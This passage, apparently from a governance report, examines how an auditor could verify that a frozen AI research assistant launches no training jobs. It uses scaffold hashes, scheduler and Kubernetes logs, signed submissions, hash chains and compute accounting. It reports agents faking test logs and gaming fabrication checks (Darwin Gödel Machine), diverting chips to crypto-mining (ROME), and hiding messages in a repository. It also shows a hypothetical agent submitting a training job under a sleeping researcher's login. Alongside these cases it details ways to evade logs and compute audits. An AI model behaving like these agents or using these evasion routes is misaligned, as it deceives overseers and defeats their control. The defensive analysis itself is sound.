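The narrow rule is much easier to check. One root hash is enough to check whether the weights are the registered ones, and neither side has to argue about what counts as a significant change. The rule arguably also covers what matters most, because the model limits what any scaffold can do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the mixed results of 2026 suggest that many scaffold changes achieve little.

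The argument for the broad rule is that people who want a freeze because they fear a feedback loop in AI research care about what the assistant can do. A system whose score rises from 20% to 50% in two weeks has changed in the way they fear. The change also matters for safety tests, because a laboratory that tests its assistant on day 1 has tested one combination of model and scaffold, and the results may not apply to the combination in use on day 30.

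*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft from MIRI, covers more than model weights in its example rules. Developers would hand over commitments to every saved version of a model and to "model scaffolds and everything else used for elicitation & inference" (elicitation means drawing out what a model can do). An AI system would also need approval before deployment, even for use only inside the company. The commitments alone would not stop a laboratory from changing a scaffold. The approval requirement could be far more restrictive if every new version needed approval again.

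The obvious objection to the broad rule is that a research assistant needs memory. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input, whether the prompt, the context or the memory. An assistant that couldn't keep notes would repeat failed experiments. A complete freeze would also stop engineers from repairing a broken tool.

But a broad rule can allow changes while requiring the laboratory to log and limit them. SkillOpt already works somewhat like this. By default, it applies at most four edits to the instructions at each step, and it records whether each one took effect, so a reader can trace every change in the final document. Such changes are also easier to audit than a difference between two weight files, because the purpose of a new line of instructions is usually plain. This advantage shrinks as scaffolds grow into large programs,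 and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code that people struggle to understand.

SkillOpt gained 23.5 points with no more than four accepted edits, so limiting the size or number of edits would not be enough. It would be better to limit measured ability. An auditor could borrow a method described in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which is to freeze the agent's instruction document at set points and test the agent with and without it. The difference shows how much of the agent's performance comes from the document rather than the weights.

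Such a limit requires a large test. Suppose the auditor allows a gain of 5 percentage points over the day-1 system, and each system solves about half of 400 problems. If the two results are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is more than the allowed gain. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 3,000 problems. Giving both systems the same problems would reduce the margin, because differences in difficulty would partly cancel out.

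### Registering the whole system

The example laboratory could apply the broad rule by registering more on day 1. Besides the root hash of the weights, it would send the auditor hashes of the instructions, the tool code, the memory store and any adapters. A signed list would state the limits on attempts and computation per task and name the other models the assistant may call. The laboratory would then send a new hash before using any changed file.

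Memory has to be handled differently, because research would stall if the auditor had to approve every note. The auditor could instead approve the rules for writing to memory and let the contents change. The laboratory would commit to each entry as the assistant wrote it, and the auditor would open a random sample at the end of the month. The auditor could check the sample for notes from an unregistered model or instructions that belonged in the registered files.

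The assistant must not control these records. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with university researchers, describes cases in which the agent faked a log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. When the researchers then asked the system to reduce such fabrication, some versions got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect it. The researchers caught this because the archive kept every change, and the agent could not modify the part of the system that maintained the archive. The example laboratory would need the same separation, with a program outside the assistant's control computing each hash and sending it to the auditor.

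## Reading the laboratory's own job logs: the Whole-Lab Inspection proposal

Hashes can show that an assistant's files stayed the same, but an auditor needs job records to check that the assistant never started a training job. The August 2026 AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would open nearly all of a laboratory's records to outside inspectors.

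Under the proposal, inspectors from the United States and China would work inside the leading AI companies as part of a slowdown agreement between the two countries. They could read messages, work logs, code and chip telemetry (measurements such as power draw and memory use), but not change anything. They could also examine hardware, question employees and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Governments could then enforce quite detailed rules. One example in the essay is a rule against AI systems starting training runs, which is the launch claim stated as a ban.

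According to the essay, most AI companies already capture employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation, and they constantly save logs of experiments and submitted jobs, so inspectors would mainly need read-only permissions. The essay argues that monitoring for forbidden training runs "may be largely trivial with human inspectors".

That is believable for large training runs. If somebody took half of the example laboratory's chips for two weeks, every researcher waiting for chips would notice. But the essay suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power, and a fine-tuning job on eight chips for ten hours would be near the bottom of that list. Small jobs can matter a lot for research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the innovations used in two well-known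 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide.

### What a job log contains

Many AI and research clusters run Slurm, an open-source scheduler that keeps a database row for every job. These are its most useful fields for an audit:

| Slurm field | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account | The login that submitted the job, and the project that pays for it | Whether a person or a program was using the login |
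| JobName | A label that the submitter chooses | Whether the label is true |
| Submit, Start, End | Times | What the job did in between |
| AllocTRES, NodeList | The chips and machines that Slurm reserved | How much of that capacity the job used |
| SubmitLine | The command that submitted the job | The contents of any script the command names |

Slurm has no standard field that records whether a job was training or inference. It can store each job's script, but only if the administrators switch that option on, so the auditor should insist on it from the first day. A row also describes a whole reservation. A researcher can reserve eight chips for a day and run a dozen programs on them, and Slurm lists those programs separately only if the researcher starts them through Slurm's own launcher.

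Other laboratories use Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. People and programs control it by sending requests to a central server, which can write an audit record of each one. The record gives the identity behind the request (user), the action (verb), its target (objectRef), the network address it came from (sourceIPs), the client software (userAgent) and the time. The client software supplies its own name, so userAgent is weak evidence. Administrators choose how much detail to keep, up to the full text of requests and replies. Without an audit policy, Kubernetes keeps no audit records.

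When a researcher submits a batch job to Kubernetes, a built-in controller creates the containers that run it, so the audit records for those containers name the controller, not the researcher. To identify the researcher, the auditor has to find the request that created the job.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload in one database, with its type, user, chip-hours, model and data. The log is meant to measure how much computing power goes into making models more capable. In the sample rows, the user column mixes staff logins with access keys and what looks like the name of a team. That may be good enough for adding up chip-hours by purpose, but either a person or an AI agent could be using a key. Dean and Larsen judge their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could hold the error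 to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. In the example laboratory, 6% of the month's chip-hours is 43,200, enough for 540 of the small fine-tuning jobs.

### Five jobs to sort

Suppose the example laboratory's log includes these five jobs. The assistant has its own login, assistant-01. The last two columns show the auditor's verdict before and after checking other records.

| Job | User | Job name | Chips × hours | From the log alone | With other records |
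|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4107 | okafor | pretrain-small | 256 × 60 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 4388 | assistant-01 | eval-suite | 16 × 3 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 4391 | assistant-01 | tune-grader | 8 × 10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4620 | hansen | sweep-17 | 8 × 10 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5015 | timer | refresh-filter | 32 × 5 | Unclear | Depends on the rule |

Job 4107 is by far the largest, at 15,360 chip-hours, but it is one of the easiest to classify because a person launched it, which makes its size irrelevant. Okafor discussed it with colleagues for a week and submitted it from her desk on day 3.

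The assistant submitted job 4388, which was labeled an evaluation. Evaluation only runs a model, so the job is permitted if the label is accurate. The auditor can check this by reading the stored script and confirming that the job saved no new weights. In job 4391, the assistant fine-tuned a small model that grades answers. That job broke the rule, and the auditor can see this in the log because the assistant used its own login.

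Job 4620 began at 03:22 on day 14. Hansen's laptop records show that she last typed at 23:10 and left a coding agent working in her session. The agent chose the settings and issued the command, but the job looks like Hansen's routine work because nothing in the scheduler's row distinguishes it from one she submitted herself.

Months ago, an engineer set a timer to start job 5015 every week, which retrains a spam filter. On day 19 the assistant rewrote the job's script to use different training data, and a second engineer approved the change after a glance. If launching a job means starting it, the timer launched this one on a person's standing order, and the job is permitted. If launching means deciding what to train, the assistant arguably launched it. The laboratory and the auditor need to agree on the definition on day 1.

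### Who launched it

Cases like job 4620 should worry an auditor most, because coding agents commonly run with the permissions of the person who started them. They can open the same files and use the same tools as that person, but the scheduler receives only the person's login.

Agents now do so much of the work that an auditor can't treat their involvement as suspicious in itself. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At such a company, nearly every training script probably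 contains some AI-written code, including the scripts that people launch legitimately.

One remedy is to give every agent its own short-lived login that names the agent, its task and the person it works for. Kubernetes already has something similar. When one identity acts on behalf of another, the audit record can list both. The scheduler could then refuse all training jobs from agent logins, which would have stopped job 4391 before it started. But separate logins only help if agents can't use anyone else's. A hurried researcher may lend an agent her own credentials, or leave them in a file the agent can read.

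Signed submissions address that weakness. The scheduler would reject any training job without a digital signature from a hardware key that works only when someone touches it. Software alone can't supply the touch, so an agent in Hansen's session could prepare job 4620 but not submit it. The signature should cover the script, the code, the list of data and the maximum number of chip-hours, and it should be valid for only one submission.

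A valid signature shows that somebody touched the key for this exact request. It doesn't show that the key's owner did so, or that they had read the script. The script might also fetch further instructions while it runs, in which case the signed text doesn't determine what the job does. The laboratory can prevent this by blocking downloads during the job and requiring the signed package to contain everything the job needs.

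Sweeps, in which a program trains many versions of a model with different settings, raise a related problem. The program often chooses the next settings from the latest results. If an AI system chooses the settings in a sweep of 200 runs, a person signs for the first run and the AI system decides on the other 199. The agreement has to state how many runs one signature covers and whether an AI system may choose their settings.

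Recorded human approval is meant to supply the missing judgement. Before a training job starts, a named person sees what the job will do and accepts or rejects it, and the log records the decision and the text that person saw. This would cover the common case in which an AI system writes a script and a researcher runs it. Under the definition of an AI-launched job used here, the researcher launched that job because her action started it.

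The value of her approval depends on how carefully she looked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention has become the bottleneck, and some employees now build tools to monitor agents instead of reading all of their output.

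Suppose the example laboratory's assistant prepares 20 training jobs a day, or 600 in the month. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 150 hours, almost a full month's work for one person. Clicking "approve" on all of them without reviewing them takes about 20 minutes and leaves the same 600 approvals in the log.

An auditor can still look for signs of careless approval. The log could record how long each request stayed open, since four seconds is too short to review a 300-line script. The auditor should also question any approver who has never rejected a request. The laboratory could mix in some requests it knows are faulty and count how many the approvers catch, or it could limit training jobs to the number its staff have time to review.

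With these measures, the auditor could test a fairly precise version of the launch claim, namely that for every training job, a named person saw the complete request and started the job with a key that no AI system could operate. Passing this test would not prove that the person made the decision. A researcher who accepts every proposal from a persuasive assistant would also pass, and the auditor could not use login or signature records to distinguish her from a colleague who thinks each proposal through.

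### Where the log itself fails

So far the auditor has had a complete and honest log to work from. Four weaknesses can undermine it:

| Weakness | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the scheduler | Block direct logins to the machines that hold the chips, and compare the log with total chip-hours | Chips missing from the inventory |
| Wrong labels | Keep every script and check jobs against independent signs such as power draw | Jobs that mix training with other work |
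| Missing or edited entries | Number the entries, link them by hashes and send the hashes outside | Entries that were false or absent from the start |
| An assistant that can write to the log | Run the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries only from the scheduler | Administrators of that machine |

An honest laboratory may have any of these weaknesses. Its database may delete old rows to save space, for example, so the auditor should set the retention period before the month begins.

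The last weakness, which is peculiar to AI audits, is that a research assistant with broad permissions may be able to access the database that records its own jobs. In most companies, the person who might tamper with a log is an employee, over whom the employer has some legal and financial hold. The Darwin Gödel Machine fabricated a test log, which is reason enough to deny the assistant access to the database. Coding agents that use an administrator's login need the same restriction.

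Hash-chaining helps reveal later edits to a log. The scheduler computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 1 has the hash 4b. Hashing entry 2 together with 4b gives 91, and hashing entry 3 together with 91 gives c6. If somebody later changes a single word in entry 2, its hash becomes 0e, and every later hash changes too. The latest hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

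The chain alone doesn't stop a laboratory that controls the log from altering it, because a computer can rewrite an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in seconds. The latest hash has to go to an outside witness. If the scheduler sends it to the auditor every hour, the auditor can use the hash received at 14:00 on day 12 to detect any later change to the entries it covers. A second, independent witness makes it harder for the laboratory to show each party a different version of the log, because the witnesses can compare hashes. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that lets anyone look for wrongly issued website certificates, has used similar techniques for years.

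The laboratory can still alter new entries for up to an hour, until a witness holds their hash, so shorter intervals are better. An entry that was false from the start is harder to deal with. If somebody labels a training job "evaluation" when submitting it, the chain preserves the false label. A job that never reached the log leaves no gap in the numbering and no broken link. The chain helps investigators by stopping the laboratory from changing its account afterwards, but to discover that the account was false, they need a record of the same event from a system that the submitter didn't control.

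### ROME: noticed by the firewall

Alibaba's developers had such a record when an AI agent misused their chips during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on their ROME model, reports that early one morning the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

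The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a configuration error or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system telemetry and the records of the agent's training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had initiated the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had also diverted chips to mining, and none of its tasks had called for the traffic or the mining.

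The reports that security alerts exposed the agent are correct. According to the paper, the first signal did not come from the training curves, which developers watch to see how well a model is learning. A scheduler log would probably not have helped either, because the agent was using chips that the developers had already assigned to training. Every field in the job's row could have been accurate while part of the capacity went to mining.

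The agent in this incident used its chips for mining and did not launch a training job. But an agent that can put its chips to one unauthorised use might put them to another, and a small training run inside the cluster might not have triggered a firewall alert. The developers could identify the agent because they happened to have detailed logs of its actions and could match them with logs from a separate system. The example laboratory therefore has good reason to have its firewall, storage system and chip telemetry each keep its own log, with synchronised clocks and hashes sent to the auditor.

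*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses ROME as a test of a scheme in which agents make promises that others can check against records of their tool use. A list of permitted network destinations could have flagged the agent's connection to an outside machine if the agent used a tool that records destinations. The scheme would miss connections and chip use that did not go through such a tool. The paper also describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a software repository meant for downloads. The repository was a permitted destination, so a log of destinations alone would have looked normal. To catch this, the log must also include what the agents did there and the result.

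### METR inside Anthropic

No laboratory has yet allowed Whole-Lab Inspection, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come fairly close at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

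METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have reached these conclusions from published information. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, so its access fell short of what AI Frontiers proposes.

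METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, but they can't check the reasoning.

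AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little by admitting inspectors, since employees change jobs, researchers publish and foreign states can steal secrets anyway. Anthropic evidently values its secrets more than that. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and offers evaluators deep access instead. This could be a reasonable compromise for a frozen assistant. The public doesn't need to read the job log as long as a regulator can read all of it, along with the auditor's unredacted findings.

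A more serious problem is that the laboratory can withdraw the auditor's access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Checking the launch claim would require similar data in much finer detail. If the laboratory ends the audit on day 15, the auditor can't certify the whole month.

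This supports part of SE Gyges's argument, made in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, according to Bot Mutiny, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

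### Residents, requests and whistleblowers

Having the laboratory hand over records on request would be cheaper than keeping an auditor on site. Scher, who works at MIRI, includes this among the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue. He expects it to be easier to introduce than resident auditors, and probably more acceptable to companies, but judges that it gives weaker evidence of compliance. He sorts the mechanisms into four groups and informally ranks those within each group by costs and benefits. Among the twelve for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, resident auditors rank second and records on request tenth.

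In the example laboratory, an outside auditor would have to know to request the records of Hansen's laptop, and nothing in the scheduler's row for job 4620 would prompt that request. A resident inspector could ask Hansen the next morning about the 03:22 start, while she still remembered what she had told the agent to do. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where, as Scher notes, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

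AI-assisted code review ranks first in the same group. An AI system would read all the code and experiment logs and pass only suspected violations to human inspectors. This would protect trade secrets and cover far more material than a resident can read. Inspectors would have to verify that the review ran every time, that nobody had tricked the AI system, and that the system was not sabotaging the check. In the example laboratory, the review would be good at finding training code under a misleading job name but less help in establishing who submitted the job.

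Whistleblowers can report things that no log contains, such as a second cluster or an order to relabel jobs. Scher ranks them first among the mechanisms for finding secret projects, and the United Nations brief lists protections for them as one of four routes to verification. Scher's model for rewards is the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests anonymous channels, and asylum for people who expose a government's project and for their families.

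He describes a related measure in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. It costs little, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. One clear benefit in the example laboratory would be that an employee who signed a false statement couldn't claim not to know the rule.

Both measures depend on somebody knowing about the violation, so they suit a conspiracy, which has to involve several people, better than a job an agent started while its user was asleep. Hansen could have signed the statement on day 14 in good faith. The laboratory could reduce this problem by sending each researcher a daily list of the jobs that ran under her login, with a simple way to tell the auditor about any she didn't recognise.

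## Reconciling chip-hours with declared work: compute accounting in the six-layer proposal

A training job that bypasses the scheduler leaves no entry in the job log, but it still occupies chips. An auditor can therefore look for it by comparing the chip-hours the cluster supplied with those the declared jobs account for. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They think chips are easier to account for than the other inputs to AI development, because high-end AI chips are specialised and fill large buildings, while data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses.

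Compute accounting is one task in a larger proposal with six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors that take outside measurements of things like power draw. The other three layers depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work by states. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully built, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

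A verification regime is still only about as strong as its weakest task, since a cheat will choose the task where detection is least likely. Perfect accounts of the example laboratory's 1,000 chips would be little use if nobody looked for undeclared chips.

### The ledger

The accounting rests on one subtraction:

unexplained remainder = (chips × hours) − declared work − idle time

For the example laboratory, the month might look like this:

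| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 | 100% |
| The assistant's inference | 520,000 | 72.2% |
| Permitted experiments | 130,000 | 18.1% |
| Idling and repair | 62,800 | 8.7% |
| Unexplained remainder | 7,200 | 1.0% |

An honest laboratory will nearly always have some remainder, because jobs crash before they write a final record, machines restart, and the clocks on different systems disagree. The auditor should look at where the missing hours fall. Spread evenly, 7,200 chip-hours come to about 14 minutes per chip per day, which looks like restarts. Ten chips running all month would give the same total, but that looks like a project left off the list. An even spread could still hide training, because the laboratory could train a model by using the whole cluster at once for 14 minutes a day.

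If the laboratory can't explain the hours, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor escalate gradually. It could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious machines more closely, then demand access that the agreement normally rules out. In an extreme case, it could demand that the laboratory switch off its clusters until the investigation ends.

### Evidence for each entry

For the top line, the auditor needs a count of the chips and a record of when they were running. Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the unit that supplies power to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for unmetered cables and backup generators. The meters also help check the idle time, which in the example is almost nine times the remainder, because a chip that the laboratory lists as broken should not be drawing much power.

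The best evidence for the declared work would be a certificate signed by the chips. When the laboratory loads a job, it would state whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. The chips' system software would check this statement against the code or the running data, then sign a certificate describing the job.

A laboratory could still withhold an unfavorable certificate. One remedy is for each chip to count the certificates it has issued, in storage that its owner can't reset. Another is for chips to lose some functions unless the auditor confirms receipt of the certificates. A third is to write the chip-hours on every certificate, so that if one is missing, its chip-hours are unaccounted for in the ledger.

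These certificates don't yet exist in a form an auditor could rely on. A program can disguise one set of weights as ordinary data, and nobody has a complete method for detecting this. The chips' security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, if their security proved inadequate, would cost $120 billion.

Sensors and re-execution can be added around existing chips. Re-running part of a job tests whether the declared code produces the declared result, but does not show what else the chips did that day. The sensors are meant to limit that other work.

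### How wrong the ledger can be

The difficulty is that an hour of chip time has no fixed output. A chip's utilisation, the share of its rated speed that a job achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. An auditor who has confirmed that a job took a certain number of operations still has to decide how many chip-hours it needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- **Assume efficiency.** The auditor divides the declared operations by the chip's rated speed and by the best utilisation that seems realistic.
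- **Infer operations from power.** The auditor estimates from measurements how many operations the chips performed, and compares this with the declared total.
- **Match the pattern.** The auditor checks whether power draw or data traffic over time looks as it should for the declared job. A cheat might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern.

A small error in estimating utilisation can hide far more compute than the example laboratory's remainder. Suppose the auditor believes that the assistant and the experiments ran at 40% utilisation, and accepts the declared 650,000 chip-hours. If the laboratory's engineers had reached 45% without disclosing it, the same work would have taken about 578,000 chip-hours. The laboratory could secretly use the other 72,000, ten times the remainder, and the ledger would still show 1% unexplained.

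If the auditor guarded against this by assuming 45% from the start, a laboratory that honestly ran at 40% would appear to be hiding 72,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would use the best utilisation engineers achieve in practice, and offer technical help to a prover that falls short of it. The help would also save the prover money, but a government might object to improving a rival's efficiency.

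Power measurements are a weak substitute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work an electricity meter could fail to rule out, assuming the meter was perfect and tamper-proof. Even that meter could miss hidden work, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format, where they are stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls.

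Suppose a job with no hidden operations could use between 8 and 10 units of energy per operation. The laboratory runs it at 8, but the auditor has to allow for 10, which leaves two spare units for every declared operation. If hidden operations in a lower-energy format use four units each, the laboratory can hide one for every two it declares, provided they fit into the machine's free time.

Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format in which the chip runs faster. The 116% is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under the observed operating conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%. For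 the example laboratory, even 5.9% equals about 42,500 chip-hours at the chips' full rated speed.

### The same computation, counted twice

During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. They therefore perform more operations than the model strictly requires, and an auditor who gives credit for the difference could let the laboratory hide undeclared work. Suppose the auditor allows a third extra for recomputation in the permitted experiments, but the laboratory recomputes nothing. A quarter of the operations credited to those experiments never happened, which frees the equivalent of 32,500 chip-hours.

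Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of performed to required operations. A cap of one would close the gap for training, but honest laboratories could then no longer save memory by recomputing intermediate results. Inference normally involves no such recomputation, so the cap would have little effect on the assistant.

A laboratory can also declare work it didn't do. If it runs a 500-chip-hour evaluation once, copies the output and declares 40 runs, the ledger will contain 19,500 chip-hours of fictitious work. Re-execution won't expose the fictitious runs, because repeating any of them gives exactly the result that the laboratory reported.

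The remedy is to search the declarations for duplicates and near-duplicates and to allow few of them, because a laboratory that needs the same answer again can normally store it. Where repetition is legitimate, the auditor could supply a fresh random number before each run and require the output to depend on it, so an old output would not pass.

Baker and colleagues regard padding as the hardest kind of inflation to counter. The laboratory submits code containing pointless calculations, claims the time they would have taken, and never runs them. Inspecting the code, perhaps with an AI model, should find crude cases. Baker and colleagues also consider a declared model whose answers someone can predict without running it in full. The auditor can counter this by asking for the model's intermediate values as well as its answers, and checking that both can be reproduced.

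### What fits inside 1%

Even if every declared entry were exact, the laboratory would still have 7,200 unexplained chip-hours, or about 10²² FLOP, enough for a good deal of research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used in the papers that introduced them. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would have allowed about half of them. That compute is usually estimated at 1–2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the remainder in the chip-hour accounts is at least five times the cap. Nine of the 36 needed negligible computation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 28 chip-hours on the example laboratory's chips.

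These figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, so the researchers probably used more, but Barnett points out that people with few chips would use them more carefully. The finding about eight H100s that Scher cites comes from the same study, and eight chips running all month would use 5,760 chip-hours. An assistant that could launch experiments within the remainder could therefore do the kind of research that a freeze is meant to reserve for humans.

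Fine-tuning can need far less. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 100 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is 29 chip-hours, or less than four hours on a single eight-chip server, at 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour (a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation). Nearly 250 such jobs would fit in the remainder. To rule out even one, the ledger would have to be accurate to one part in 25,000, or about three and a half seconds per chip per day, and no method that Baker and colleagues describe is close to that accurate.

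The table below compares some possible violations on the laboratory's known chips. The third column assumes the declared entries are exact, and the fourth assumes utilisation might have been 45% instead of 40%.

| Hidden activity | Chip-hours | Exact entries | Uncertain utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster for two weeks | 168,000 | Excluded | Excluded |
| A training run of 10²³ FLOP | 69,400 | Excluded | Possible |
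| Eight chips for the whole month | 5,760 | Possible | Possible |
| The fine-tuning job above | 29 | Possible | Possible |

Compute accounting can thus rule out a large secret project, such as training a successor to the assistant from scratch on a big share of the cluster. It can't establish the launch claim, because a job of 29 chip-hours would go unnoticed. But it can put an upper bound on how much work went unlogged, and verifiers must rely on the job log and the signed submissions for the rest.

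Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of material a plant should hold according to its records and the amount measured. Published British accounts for 2003–04 listed 29.6 kg of plutonium at Sellafield as unaccounted for. The operator attributed the figure to measurement and said that no material had gone missing. But the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a bomb might be made, so the uncertainty in the accounts exceeded that amount. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

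Nuclear inspectors have one advantage over a compute auditor, which is that plutonium is still there to be weighed later. When the figures are doubtful, as Baker and colleagues note, the agency can have a plant's whole inventory established again, at considerable cost. A compute auditor can recount the laboratory's chips but can't measure afterwards what they did, so the meters have to be running from the first day.

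### Work split into small pieces

A laboratory might also divide one large job into many small ones, each too small to attract attention. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting threshold. The small jobs can run one after another, each continuing from the weights the last one saved, or they can run at the same time in different places and exchange updates. The laboratory can also disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

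Their detection method is designed for cloud companies and rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's operations, speed and data traffic.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator.
5. The customer wants the model within about 18 months.

The last assumption matters because the method aims only to slow secret training. Seferis and Fist consider it good enough to make a training run take three years or more, since the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

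The method first classifies a job as training if the customer says it is, or if its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines all exceed set thresholds. If only some of them do, the job counts as "potentially training". The suggested threshold for operations is 10²⁴ where the law applies at 10²⁶, so that the pieces of a larger run still show up.

For each customer, the method then combines suspicious jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the combined operations exceed the legal threshold or the combined speed exceeds a separate limit. The proposed speed limit is low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job won't help much, because a cheat can add fake activity but can't remove the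 operations that training needs.

This argument rests on assumptions and has not been tested on real cloud records. The authors identified one case in which it fails, when training is spread over many sites that hardly need to communicate. Existing methods had already cut communication about 500-fold, though only for small models on four servers of eight chips. The authors doubted that this would work at the frontier, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published two months later, warns that recent advances could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, which developers might arrange to avoid registration and monitoring.

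The thresholds are also far too high for the example laboratory, which performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in the whole month. The frozen-assistant rule has no minimum size, so splitting a prohibited job wouldn't make it legal, but the pieces could be harder to notice. A 29-chip-hour job cut into 58 half-hour pieces would look much like the failed starts and restarts in the remainder.

Adding up related jobs still works at this scale if the auditor groups them by files instead of by customer. Each piece of a sequential run has to read weights that an earlier piece wrote. The storage system can record those reads and writes, so the auditor can follow the chain from one saved file to the next, however short the individual jobs were. A chain that ends in a new set of weights must correspond to a declared training job. This works only if the storage log is complete and the laboratory has no unmonitored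 disks.

### Chips outside the ledger

So far we have assumed that the subtraction starts from a complete count of the laboratory's chips. If the laboratory rents or hides others, the unexplained chip-hours can come to zero no matter what those chips do.

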